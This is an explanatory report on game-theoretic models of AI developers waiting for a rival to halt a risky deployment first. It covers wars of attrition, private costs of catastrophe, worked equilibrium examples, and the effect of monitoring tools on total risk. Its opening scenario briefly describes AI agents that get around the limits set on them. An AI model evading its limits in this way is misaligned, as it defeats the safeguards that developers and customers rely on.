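# Standoffs between AI developers over who halts a risky deployment first

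## What a standoff over halting an AI deployment is

A standoff between AI developers is a period in which each could halt a risky system but would rather a rival did so first, and all face the same disaster until one does. Suppose two firms sell competing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a customer's computers with little supervision. Both firms know that their agents sometimes get around their limits, and that one bad enough failure would ruin both businesses and hurt many other people. Each runs its agent with weak checks because the other does. If the first firm withdraws its agent for repairs, its customers switch to the second, which can then restore its own checks without pressure from a rival. This ends the danger for everyone, but only the first firm loses business.

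Every day, each firm decides whether to halt or hold out. Economists call halting first a concession. A firm that concedes gets a payoff of 0. If its rival concedes instead, the firm gains v, the prize of outlasting, which is whatever it would have given up by halting. If disaster comes before either concedes, the firm loses c, its cost of catastrophe. Both firms rank v above 0 and 0 above −c, so each wants one of them to halt but prefers that it be the other.

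Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, analyse a game with this structure. Their main example is international conflict, and their others include price wars. The game is a war of attrition, in which each party chooses how long to hold out, loses by waiting, and takes the prize if it is the last to concede. They score disaster as 0, conceding as 1 and prevailing as 1 plus a benefit. These scores represent the same preferences as the payoffs above, since adding c to each of those payoffs and dividing by c gives a benefit of v/c. Only the ratio of v to c matters, so a firm that considers disaster twice as bad behaves like a firm with half as much to gain.

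### What waiting costs

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. The accumulated hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over time, and the chance of having avoided disaster so far is e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month. Over a year, the accumulated hazard is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. The probability is slightly below 12 per cent because the disaster can happen only once. Sorokin and Winter use the term "planned exposure" for the accumulated hazard that a party is prepared to bear before it concedes.

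Suppose v is 10, c is 20, and each month in which both firms hold out carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If one firm halts today, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. If the first halt comes after a month, the expected payoffs, seen from today, drop to −2 for the firm that halts and 7 for its rival. Neither firm knows when the other will give out, but a firm that knew its rival would halt after three months would still wait, because waiting is worth about 1.9 and halting today is worth 0. If the wait were four months, its value would fall to about −0.3, and the firm should halt at once.

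### Four games that look similar

In the simplest games, two firms each choose once, at the same time, whether to halt. The table shows one firm's payoff in each case; the rival's payoffs mirror them. In the last row, "neither halts" means that neither firm ever halts, so disaster eventually happens. That row also assumes that if both firms halt at the same time, each has an even chance of winning the prize.

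| Game | Both halt | Only this firm halts | Only the rival halts | Neither halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Trust game (stag hunt) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Standoff (v = 10, c = 20) | 5 | 0 | 10 | −20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by holding out whatever its rival does. Holding out earns it 3 rather than 2 if the rival halts, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival also holds out. Both firms therefore hold out and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had halted. Since neither firm would halt alone, the question of who gives way first doesn't arise.

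In the trust game, a firm that is sure its rival will halt has no temptation to hold out, because halting gives it a payoff of 3 and holding out gives it 2. A firm holds out only if it fears halting alone. Game theorists call an outcome an equilibrium if no party could gain by changing only its own choice. The trust game has two equilibria, one in which both firms halt and one in which both hold out. To reach the first, each firm needs assurance that the other will halt.

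The standoff has the same order of payoffs as the game of chicken. Each side does best if its rival gives way and worst if neither does. But chicken ends after one move, and the players are certain to crash if neither gives way. When neither firm gives way in a standoff, both continue for another month at a 10 per cent risk and then face the choice again, knowing that the other held out.

The fourth related game, the preemption game, also unfolds over time, and the player who moves first has the advantage. For example, two firms might be deciding when to launch a product. Each month of work improves it, but the firm that launches later gets only what is left of the market.

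| First move comes | Preemption: first to launch | Preemption: the other firm | Standoff: first to halt | Standoff: the other firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| After one month | 6 | 1 | −2 | 7 |
| After two months | 9 | 0 | −3.8 | 4.3 |

Suppose firms that launch together split the total evenly. Both would like to wait two months and get 4.5 each. But a firm that expects its rival to launch after two months gets 6 by launching after one, and a firm that expects its rival to launch after one month gets 4 by launching immediately, compared with 3.5 by launching at the same time as its rival. So both launch immediately and get 3 each. This is a preemption game, in which firms act too early, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the deployment of artificial general intelligence as one. In the standoff columns, the firm that moves second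 does better at every date and delay makes both firms poorer, so firms act too late.

Two preferences therefore define a standoff. Each firm must prefer to continue if it knows its rival has halted, which rules out the trust game. It must also prefer halting alone to neither firm ever halting, which rules out the prisoner's dilemma.

### Which game is the AI race?

People commonly describe a standoff over halting an AI deployment as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) made the usual argument that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but whoever slows down alone risks commercial and strategic defeat.

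Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think this is wrong for states racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They accept the racers' premise that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race would therefore give the state that is behind a reason to attack before the leader finishes, and would make losing control of the system both more likely and worse. Each side would then want both to hold back, which makes the race a trust game.

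Part of the disagreement over what kind of game the race is may simply come from different assumptions about how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose winning is worth 10, catastrophe −20 and joint restraint 0. If q is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, racing while the rival holds back is worth 10(1 − q) − 20q. This is better than joint restraint only if q is under one third, so the temptation of the prisoner's dilemma exists only below that threshold. If catastrophe is worth −190 instead, the threshold is 5 per cent.

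*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), maps the choices of two states in a similar way. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and varies the harm from losing control and the gap in capability between the states. When the harm is great enough, both states pause of their own accord. When it is small, and especially when the states are about equally capable, both race. (The paper calls this region "preemption", though it includes the prisoner's dilemma.) There is also a trust region, and an odd fourth one where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. None of the four is chicken, which is unsurprising because in the model one state's pause neither stops its rival from racing nor removes the danger from the rival's system.

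A laboratory game can change type depending on whether its payoffs are counted per round or over the whole game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, uses a race in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. Game theorists call a single round of this game a deadlock, because the players are better off both being unsafe. Over the whole race, each player earns 59 if both play safe, and an expected 68 multiplied by the probability of escaping an accumulated risk if both play unsafe. Once that risk passes about 13 per cent, mutual safety is worth more, and the players have a social dilemma.

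*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology whose advance may end all their profits. If the risk is low relative to the gains, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops, which is the trust game again. But when news of a stop arrives late, each firm would rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. The delay alone turns the trust game into a war of attrition, even though the firms value every outcome as they did before.

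There is probably no single right name for the AI race, so it is better to ask whether the two comparisons hold in each case. Executives who say they would pause if everyone else did have answered neither question, because halting together is better than carrying on together in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the trust game. The second comparison is harder to satisfy, because halting alone is better than neither developer halting only if one halt removes a good part of the danger. That is plausible when the danger comes from the rivalry, as with the two firms and their thin checks, but much less plausible when the remaining system would be just as dangerous without a competitor.

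### What each side knows about the other

If both firms knew v and c for both sides, they could at least work out which of them had more reason to give way. In practice, how much a firm fears a catastrophe depends on its owners, its finances and the convictions of the people who run it, and rivals can only guess at these. Each firm's cost of catastrophe is therefore private information. This cost is the firm's type, and its rival knows only the distribution it is drawn from.

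A firm's type can determine whether holding out is ever worthwhile. With a 10 per cent monthly risk, a firm whose c is 200 expects to lose 20 by holding out another month. That is twice the value of the prize, so the firm should halt whatever it believes about the rival. A firm whose c is 20 expects to lose only 2, so waiting a month is worthwhile if the rival is more than about 20 per cent likely to give way in that time. The rival's concession rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that it gives way, given that it has not yet done so.

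But the rival is making the same calculation. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each type of each firm, in which no type could do better by switching plans, given the odds it assigns to the rival's types. In the equilibria of these models, the firms that fear catastrophe most halt first.

The remaining term, discounting, means valuing a payoff less the later it comes, at a rate r per unit of time. At a rate of 1 per cent a month, a prize of 10 that arrives in a year is worth 10 × e^(−0.12), or about 8.9, today. Discounting is easy to confuse with the chance of surviving a hazard, which has the same formula. A longer wait raises the chance that disaster has struck, but a firm that discounts also cares less about a distant disaster than a near one.

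### Origins

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how a country could credibly threaten something as suicidal as nuclear war. His answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance", which he later summarized as "The risk is intended, but not the disaster" (quoted in Hwang, 2025, *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*). A man who says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" becomes credible only when he starts to rock the boat, because it may then go over whether he wants it to or not. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper as one goes down, where nobody can say exactly how great the risk of slipping is.

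An AI firm that keeps a dangerous product on sale mostly wants the revenue and may not intend to frighten anyone. Schelling wrote that such a threat can be a by-product of things a country does for other reasons. He also saw that the opponent may respond to the risk by standing firm and hoping that whoever started it backs down.

The mathematics came from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, studied contests that animals settle without fighting, by displaying at each other until one leaves. The winner gains v, and both animals lose m, which grows with the length of the contest. No fixed length of stay can persist in a population. If every animal leaves at the same moment, one that stays slightly longer wins every time. If that moment comes so late that m exceeds half of v, an animal that leaves at once also does better, because the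 average contest is a net loss. A random length of stay can persist if animals give up at a constant rate of 1/v per unit of m. The two animals' combined losses from displaying then average v, the full value of the prize. Maynard Smith added that declarations of intent are useless here, because if the animal that announced the shorter stay had to leave, every animal would announce that it would stay forever.

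His animals suffer steady, certain losses, while Schelling's countries lose nothing until a disaster takes everything. Schelling called a 1 per cent risk of disaster each week "somewhat similar" to steady weekly damage worth 1 per cent of the disaster. If we treat risk as steady damage in this way, the model of a display between two animals also describes a standoff between two developers, with planned exposure to the risk replacing length of stay.

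### The assumptions of the simplest model

In Sorokin and Winter's model, the parties can only concede or continue, and cannot make each other offers. The simplest model of a standoff rests on five other assumptions, most of which are doubtful for AI.

- There are two parties. With a third developer still running, the first halt would not end the contest.
- The risk is exogenous: it follows its own course, whatever the parties build or how fast they build it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume the contrary, that the hazard rises as the most capable system pulls ahead of what safety research can handle.
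- One halt ends the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a system that is already too capable remains dangerous during a pause, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes the same point about models already in use.
- The rival sees a halt at once, and the halt is final. *Racing to Ruin* starts from both conditions and then drops the first, with the result described above. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a firm that has paused can resume at any time.
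- Nobody discounts the future, so a catastrophe in ten years weighs as much as one tomorrow. Fudenberg and Koh's firms discount in both papers.

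## Private costs of catastrophe and who gives way first

Two developers can face the same disaster and have very different costs of catastrophe, partly because one has more to lose. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that disaster affects the firms only by ending their profits for good. A firm's cost of catastrophe, c, is then the present value of the profits it would otherwise have earned. In their model, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, so the more advanced firm has more to lose. Outsiders could at least estimate this part of c from company accounts.

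The other parts are harder to see. A company can lose no more in court than it owns, so a firm with large businesses elsewhere has more to fear from damages than a start-up that would go bankrupt. How much more depends on insurance contracts and on what the company's lawyers privately think of untested law. Owners and executives would also differ in whether they felt the deaths of strangers as a loss of their own or thought mainly of the share price.

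Firms also disagree about how likely disaster is. Strictly, this is a disagreement about the hazard rate, λ, rather than c, but a firm's decision depends on the product of the two. A firm that thinks disaster half as likely therefore behaves like one that thinks it half as bad, and the models can include both differences in c. This approach is imperfect because both firms face the same underlying risk. If a rival has tested its agents thoroughly and still keeps them on sale, a firm may take this as a sign that the risk is small and lower its own c. Sorokin and Winter rule this out by assuming that each side's stakes are independent of the other's, and they make no claim about cases where the stakes have a common part. For AI, independence may be the hardest assumption to justify.

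Rivals may also differ in what they stand to gain from winning. Roussel and colleagues calculate how high the cost of losing control must be before a state would rather pause, provided its rival is pausing. They calculate this threshold separately for the state leading a race and the state trailing it. Two states that fear disaster equally can therefore choose differently if one is ahead.

In some models of AI competition, such as the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the cost of disaster does not affect the decision to deploy, because the leader and the follower bear it equally. In a standoff, the cost does affect a firm's decision, because the danger lasts until one firm halts.

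### Why announcements do not reveal it

If a firm could convince its rival that it had no fear of disaster and would never halt, the rival would halt at once, because each further day would bring risk and no prospect of the prize. Being believed is therefore worth v to any firm, frightened or not, so every firm would make the claim and the rival would learn nothing from it. Maynard Smith made the same point about animals that announce how long they will stay. Sorokin and Winter cite the political scientist James Fearon for the same problem in war, where each side misjudges the other and has reason to misrepresent itself.

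A firm may do more than talk, since Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, points out that players may have an incentive to spend effort on appearing to value the prize highly. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, finds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make her stronger, so a firm that refuses to discuss its fears may do better than one that denies having any.

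A firm's admission that it fears catastrophe would be easier to believe than a denial, because admitting fear encourages the rival to wait. For the same reason, a firm in these models has no motive to admit it. AI executives do warn in public that their technology could be catastrophic, but they may be addressing legislators or recruits, and a warning about harm to the world does not show how long a firm is willing to hold out. A rival can instead learn from behaviour that a frightened firm would be unwilling to copy, which in a standoff means continuing to run the risk.

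### When holding out stops being worthwhile

Take a firm that is deciding whether to hold out for one more short interval, dt. The rival halts in that time with probability h·dt, which gains the firm v. Disaster strikes with probability λ·dt, which costs it c. If neither happens, the firm can still halt at the end of the interval and get 0, exactly as it could at the start. The interval is therefore worth (h·v − λ·c)·dt. The firm should hold out while this is positive, and it reaches its point of concession when

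h·v = λ·c

The condition does not depend on the danger a firm has already survived, so a firm that has come through a dangerous year has no more reason to continue than one that has just entered and faces the same h.

The remaining unknown, h, depends on the rival's own calculation. Suppose each firm knows the other's costs and both are wavering, so that each halts at random and neither is sure to go first. Let the hazard rate be 0.1 a month, the prize 10 for both firms, and the cost of a catastrophe 20 for one firm and 10 for the other. The fearful firm wavers only if its calmer rival halts at a rate of 0.2 a month, and the calmer firm wavers only if the fearful one halts at a rate of 0.1. Oddly, the firm that fears disaster less therefore gives way twice as often. Levin (2004), in the lecture notes *Wars of Attrition*, finds the same pattern when the players' prizes differ, but thinks it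 more realistic that the weaker player would drop out immediately, which is also an equilibrium.

When costs are private, each firm plans a definite time to halt, and the more fearful firms, those with higher costs, plan earlier times, which restores the expected order. Suppose firms with cost x are halting. They are indifferent between halting and waiting, so h = λ·x/v. A firm with cost c gains h·v − λ·c by waiting, which equals λ·(x − c). This is positive while firms with higher costs are still halting and negative once x has fallen below c, so each firm waits until x falls to its own cost and then halts.

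### A worked example

The following example is original to this report, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose each firm's loss in a disaster, c, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the prize for outlasting its rival, v, is 1, so no firm would lose more in a disaster than it would gain by outlasting its rival. If we measure the length of the standoff by accumulated hazard, H, instead of in months, the condition requires the rival's concession rate per unit of hazard to equal c/v.

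1. Write c(H) for the cost of a firm that halts when the accumulated hazard is H. More fearful firms have halted already, so a rival that is still running has a cost somewhere between 0 and c(H).
2. As H rises a little, c(H) falls a little. The chance that the rival halts in that step is the size of the fall divided by c(H), which gives a concession rate of −c′(H)/c(H).
3. The condition sets this equal to c(H)/v. Dividing both sides by c(H) gives −c′(H)/c(H)² = 1/v.
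4. The left-hand side is the rate at which 1/c(H) grows, so 1/c(H) grows steadily by 1/v for each unit of hazard.
5. A firm with a cost of 1 can never expect to outlast anyone, so it halts at once. Hence c(0) = 1 and 1/c(H) = 1 + H/v.

A firm with cost c therefore halts at H = v(1/c − 1), which is its planned exposure. Firms still running at H have costs below v/(v + H). With v = 1 and a hazard rate of 0.1 a month, the standoff proceeds as follows.

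| Accumulated hazard | Months | Cost of a firm halting now | Chance of disaster by now if nobody ever halts | Chance that the standoff is still going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 22% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 63% | 9% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.25 | 95% | 0.3% |

Half of all standoffs end within two and a half months, about 32 per cent of the total in a halt and 18 per cent in disaster. Yet half of all firms plan to hold out for more than ten months if necessary, even though disaster would more likely than not happen before then. They accept this risk because they expect their rival to halt first.

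To find how often disaster wins overall, take each small step of hazard in turn. Disaster ends the standoff in that step if it has not struck before, which has probability e^(−H), and if neither firm has halted, which has probability (v/(v + H))². Adding up the product of these two over all values of H gives

chance of disaster = v − v²·e^v·E₁(v)

Here E₁(v) is the exponential integral, the area under the curve e^(−x)/x from x = v to infinity. It has no simpler formula, but its values can be found in mathematical tables. When v = 1, E₁(v) is about 0.219 and the chance of disaster is about 40 per cent.

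| Prize (v), when the highest possible cost is 1 | Chance that disaster comes first |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 64% |

The chance that disaster comes first depends on the prize relative to what the firms would lose in a catastrophe. The hazard rate drops out of the formula because firms that face a higher risk halt sooner. For small prizes the chance is slightly below v, so if the largest loss a firm could suffer is a hundred times the prize, disaster comes first in about 1 per cent of standoffs. Anyone who thinks AI developers regard a catastrophe as far worse than losing customers should expect the numbers at the top of the table. Sorokin and Winter prove the same general tendency in their own version of the game, where peace becomes less likely when both sides have more to gain by prevailing.

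These figures all describe the equilibrium in which both firms follow the same rule. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) show that, with private information, there is generally also a continuum of equilibria in which the firms follow different rules.

### What each firm learns from the other's persistence

At the start of the example, each firm knows only that its rival's cost lies between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. If both firms are still running when H reaches 1, each can infer, without any announcement, that its rival's cost is below 0.5, because a firm with a higher cost would already have halted. The average cost among the firms that would have lasted this long is 0.25.

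As a result, the rival's concession rate falls. Per unit of hazard, it is c(H)/v, or 1/(v + H). With v = 1, it starts at 1 and drops to 0.5 when H is 1 and 0.25 when H is 3. At a hazard rate of 0.1 a month, the rival's chance of giving way in a given month is about 10 per cent at first, 5 per cent after ten months and 2.5 per cent after thirty. Either firm may halt, so the combined rate is twice as high. At first, a halt is therefore twice as likely as a disaster to come next. The two are equally likely after ten months, and disaster is more likely after that.

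The longer a standoff lasts, the less likely it is to end well, even though neither firm has become more reckless. A firm with a cost of 0.5 that halts after ten months still has the same view of the danger as when it started. It planned from the start to hold out only while it had a fair chance of facing a more fearful rival, and by the tenth month it no longer does.

The best-known model of this reasoning about an opponent who stays concerns business failure. *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) considers two firms in a market with room for only one. Each knows its own costs but not its rival's, and decides only when to leave. As time passes, each firm thinks it more likely that its rival has low costs, because a rival with high costs would have left already. The model also allows a small chance that a firm's costs are low enough for it to stay forever, which leaves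 only one equilibrium.

*War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) restates the model with uniformly distributed costs, and its figures illustrate the exit rule. A firm earns 100 a second while it shares the market and 400 once it is alone, minus its own cost per second. Future money loses 1 per cent of its value each second. A firm with a cost of 250 loses 150 a second by staying. If its rival leaves, it makes 150 a second from then on, which is worth 15,000. It should stay only while the rival is at least 1 per cent likely to leave in the next second. A firm with a cost of 350 loses 250 a second and would win only 5,000, so it should stay only while that chance is at least 5 per cent.

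The rule has the same form as h·v = λ·c, except that the firm faces a steady loss instead of a risk of disaster. In the market, a high cost makes waiting more expensive and also shrinks the prize. In the standoff, a firm's fear of disaster makes waiting worse but doesn't shrink the prize, because the danger is over once the rival halts. Both effects therefore contribute to the spread between early and late leavers in the market, while the spread in the standoff comes only from differences in how bad waiting is.

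Economists have applied the market version to real industries. Takahashi (2013) adapted it to markets with more than two firms and estimated it using data on American cinemas between 1949 and 1955, when television was taking their audiences. Takahashi wanted to measure how much competition and uncertainty about rivals delayed closures. No comparable data exist for AI developers, whose standoffs are few and recent.

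### Why only the ratio of prize to cost affects behaviour

Dividing the concession condition by c gives h·(v/c) = λ, so v and c affect when a firm halts only through their ratio. Levin observes the same of his players.

A model with private costs and a common prize therefore describes the same conduct as one with private prizes and a common cost. Sorokin and Winter use the second kind, as did Nalebuff (1986) in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*. In Sorokin and Winter's game, v/c is the benefit that varies from party to party. Their general formula for a party's planned exposure multiplies the benefit of each weaker type the party would outlast by the rate at which such types give way, then adds up the products. In the worked example, the chance that v/c exceeds z is v/z, so types with benefit z give way at rate 1/z and the product is always 1. The sum is then the party's own benefit,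 v/c, minus the lowest benefit, v, which equals v(1/c − 1), the same planned exposure as before.

The example breaks one of Sorokin and Winter's conditions, an upper limit on the benefit, because v/c grows without limit as c approaches 0. The calculation above holds without that limit, but their theorems about what helps or harms peace depend on it. Those theorems therefore apply directly only if even the boldest developer has some minimum fear of disaster.

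Conclusions about who is better off do not carry over between the two versions. Measuring each firm's payoff in units of its own c doesn't change its decisions, but it does change its weight in any average. Suppose a new rule gains 0.1 for a firm with a cost of 0.1 and loses 0.5 for a firm with a cost of 1. In money, the pair loses 0.4. In units of their own costs, the first gains 1 and the second loses 0.5, so the pair appears to be better off. In the worked example, such an average is infinite because a few firms with costs close to zero outweigh all the others.

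A bigger prize can leave the competitors better or worse off. Sorokin and Winter give an example in which each side's average benefit rises from one half to two thirds, but the chance of peace falls from 87 to 81 per cent and each side's expected payoff falls from 1.155 to 1.120. They contrast this with a result of Nalebuff's in which both sides gain when conceding becomes less costly relative to winning. In the worked example, raising the prize from 0.5 to 3 raises each developer's average payoff in money from 0.09 to 0.27, even though disaster becomes more than twice as likely. The payoff only triples while the prize grows sixfold, because disaster destroys much of the gain. Developers would still welcome the change, but everyone else would be worse off, since c includes harm to outsiders only as far as a developer cares about it or has to pay for it.

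### More than two developers

With more than two developers, the outcome depends on how many must halt before the danger ends. Levin's notes cover the case where one is enough, using the example of penguins at the edge of the ice, each hoping another will jump in first and reveal whether there are sharks. Each developer is willing to wait longer because any of the others may halt first. With two rivals instead of one, it plans to accept twice as much exposure to the risk. In the worked example with v = 1, adding a third developer raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 45 per cent, even though one more firm could end the standoff.

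For AI, it seems more likely that all but one developer would have to halt. Much then depends on whether a developer that has halted is out of danger. Levin illustrates this with a faculty meeting that continues until enough people volunteer for a committee. If volunteers may leave at once, all the reluctant people give in almost immediately, except the last few who still have a chance of escaping the job. If volunteers must stay until the meeting ends, giving in early saves them no time, and they hold out as long as they would in a smaller group.

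Like the volunteer who must stay, a developer that halts while two others carry on is still exposed, because a disaster that ruined the whole industry, or did worse, would reach it anyway. The standoff then lasts until all but one developer have given way. Under the same assumptions as before, disaster occurs about 61 per cent of the time with three developers. If halting removed a firm from danger, the most fearful of the three would leave almost at once, and the other two would continue the standoff.

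### When capability is the secret

In another group of models, the uncertainty is about capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study two states that are racing to build a dangerous military technology and fear disaster equally, but are uncertain how capable each state is. Each chooses how much to invest in safety, s, between 0 and 1, which reduces its performance in the race one for one. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states. A state gets 1 if it wins and deploys safely, 0 after a disaster, and something in between if its rival deploys safely. The authors call the gap between this last payoff and 1 enmity.

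Better performance does not guarantee victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a parameter, m, for how decisive a lead is. A state ahead by 1 in performance wins with probability e^m/(e^m + 1), which is 73 per cent when m is 1 and over 99 per cent when m is 5. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up some safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

One analysis compares races in which states' capabilities are unknown even to their owners, known only to their owners, or public. Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, but those that discover they are level cut safety drastically to get ahead. On balance, publicity lowers the risk, except in highly decisive races, where close rivals add more risk than wide gaps remove.

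In this race the parties choose once, before anything happens, so neither can learn from the other's persistence. A state also sets the level of danger itself, whereas a firm in the standoff can only stay exposed or leave. Whether secrecy about capability or about fear of catastrophe matters more for AI probably depends on the decision. Rivals can judge each other's capability fairly well from products and published tests, at least for systems on sale, but no comparable test measures how much a company fears a catastrophe.

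Publishing that fear, if it were possible, would also have uncertain effects. Suppose both firms' costs became public in the worked example. If the more fearful firm then halted at once, the danger would disappear. But if both wavered, as in the peculiar equilibrium with known costs, the chance of disaster would be v/(v + c₁ + c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the firms' costs. With v = 1, that chance averages 52 per cent over all possible costs, compared with 40 per cent when costs are secret.

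## What rising risk changes and what it leaves the same

In the simplest model, disaster is just as likely to come before either firm halts when the danger grows quickly as when it grows slowly. The firms give way sooner when risk rises faster, but the more fearful firm still halts first. In the worked example, the hazard rate was constant and dropped out of the formula for the chance of disaster. The result also holds for a rate that rises, falls or jumps.

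### Replacing the calendar with accumulated hazard

The proof uses accumulated hazard, H, instead of the date to measure time throughout the standoff. Measured this way, time passes quickly in dangerous months and slowly in safe ones.

1. As long as there is always some danger, the clock never stops, so every date matches exactly one reading. A plan to halt on a certain date is also a plan to halt at a certain reading.
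2. The chance of getting to reading H without a disaster is e^(−H), whatever path the risk took to get there.
3. A firm's payoff, whether 0, v or −c, does not depend on the date.
4. Once both plans are in clock readings, the hazard rate therefore appears nowhere in either firm's expected payoff. Two standoffs with different paths of risk are the same game, with the same equilibria.
5. Each type of firm has the same planned exposure on every path, so the chance of disaster is also the same. Only the conversion from readings back to dates differs.

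The concession condition, h·v = λ·c, leads to the same conclusion. If λ doubles, firms use up their planned exposures twice as fast, so the rival's concession rate, h, doubles too. Both sides of the condition double, so a firm that was about to halt still is.

In the worked example, with v = 1 and a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a month, a firm with a cost of 0.5 halts after ten months, when H reaches 1. If the rate is instead 0.1 times the number of months elapsed, H is 0.05t² after t months, and the firm halts after about four and a half. (This and the other extensions of the worked example below are own arithmetic. The numbers are the same in years if the hazard rates are per year.)

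| Firm's cost (c) | Planned exposure (H) | Months until it halts, constant risk | Months until it halts, rising risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 30 | 7.7 |

Disaster comes before a halt in about 40 per cent of cases on either risk path. The most fearful firms halt slightly later under rising risk, because it starts from zero and takes two months to catch up with the risk on the other path. The boldest firms change their halting dates most.

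The proof shows that both standoffs have the same equilibria, but it doesn't show that the firms would play the same one in each. A frightening month might convince everyone that a particular firm always gives in, and that belief could sustain itself. Sorokin and Winter close this gap by using one rule to select an equilibrium for every path of risk.

### Nalebuff's neutrality result

The original result comes from Nalebuff's 1986 paper on brinkmanship and nuclear deterrence, subtitled "The Neutrality of Escalation". According to Sorokin and Winter, he showed that the expected damage from a continuous game of brinkmanship does not depend on how escalation translates into risk. They prove the same for the probability of peace, meaning the chance that someone concedes before disaster. Their scale of escalation could be a ladder of military steps instead of time, and the same argument would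 apply if each step became twice as dangerous.

They conclude that we cannot presume arms control makes peace more likely if it only slows the growth of risk, because each side will then stay in the confrontation for longer. Measures such as hotlines, buffer zones, early warning and tighter control over launches may all still be worth having, for instance because they make a disaster less severe.

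Likewise, if a monitoring tool halved the monthly chance of an AI agent causing a disaster, two firms in a standoff would hold out twice as long and run the same total risk. The tool would still delay any disaster, which most people would want and which might give someone time to fix the underlying fault. The firms in the model place no value on delay because they don't discount the future.

This conclusion depends on both firms adjusting their plans exactly, and several things could prevent that.

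### Firms that misjudge the risk

Sorokin and Winter assume that both parties know how the risk will change over time, and that each knows the other knows it. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that this assumption can be far from true. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, model the crisis as a war of attrition in which each side privately knows how bad a catastrophe would be for it. The risk of nuclear war rises each day, and neither side can control it except by conceding. They also collect estimates made at the time. On the day the American blockade of Cuba began, President Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent, and others attribute to him a later estimate of between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior member of a working group, and his immediate superiors put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Ellsberg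 later decided that the senior officials with higher estimates had been right, because they knew more about how far the leaders were losing control.

These people were all on the same side, but their estimates differed by a factor of at least twenty. AI developers lack a long record of disasters from which to estimate a hazard rate, so their estimates may well be no better.

Neutrality fails if both firms make the same mistake about the hazard rate, because they decide when to halt using the rate they believe, but the chance of disaster depends on the true rate. If the true hazard is twice what both believe, each firm bears twice the exposure it intended, as it would if the prize were twice as large. In the worked example with v = 1, this raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 55 per cent. If the true hazard is half what they believe, the chance falls to 27 per cent.

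The monitoring tool therefore lowers the risk if the firms don't change their plans in response. If it halves the hazard and the firms halt on the dates they had already planned, the chance of disaster falls from 40 to 27 per cent. If both firms learn about the tool and delay their halts to match, the chance goes back to 40 per cent. It would be hard to base a policy on the firms not knowing about the tool, since they would normally install it themselves.

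If only one firm underestimates the risk, it outlasts more rivals. The total risk then depends on how much its rival knows about the error.

### Risk that levels off or arrives all at once

Sorokin and Winter also assume that disaster would eventually be certain if neither side ever conceded. Dixit and colleagues make it certain on the last of their thirteen daily steps, which lets them solve the game backwards from that step. A constant hazard rate satisfies Sorokin and Winter's weaker assumption, because even a small monthly risk makes disaster certain eventually if it continues indefinitely.

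But the total risk may have a ceiling, because a repair might remove the danger or the danger might never have been real. Suppose both firms think there is a 37 per cent chance that their agents cannot cause a disaster. However long they wait, they would put the total risk at no more than 63 per cent, which corresponds to an accumulated hazard of 1. Each month without a disaster makes them more confident that their agents are safe.

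The firms' behaviour then depends on what each gets if the danger passes while both are still running. Suppose they split the prize, so that each gets 0.5. Once the remaining risk is small enough, no firm would give up its half to avoid it, so firms stop halting well before the danger ends. With a ceiling of 63 per cent, the firms follow their usual plans until H reaches about 0.45. By then every firm with a cost above 0.69 would have halted, and the rest hold out to the end.

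| Total risk if nobody ever halts | A firm halts first | Disaster comes first | The danger passes with both still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
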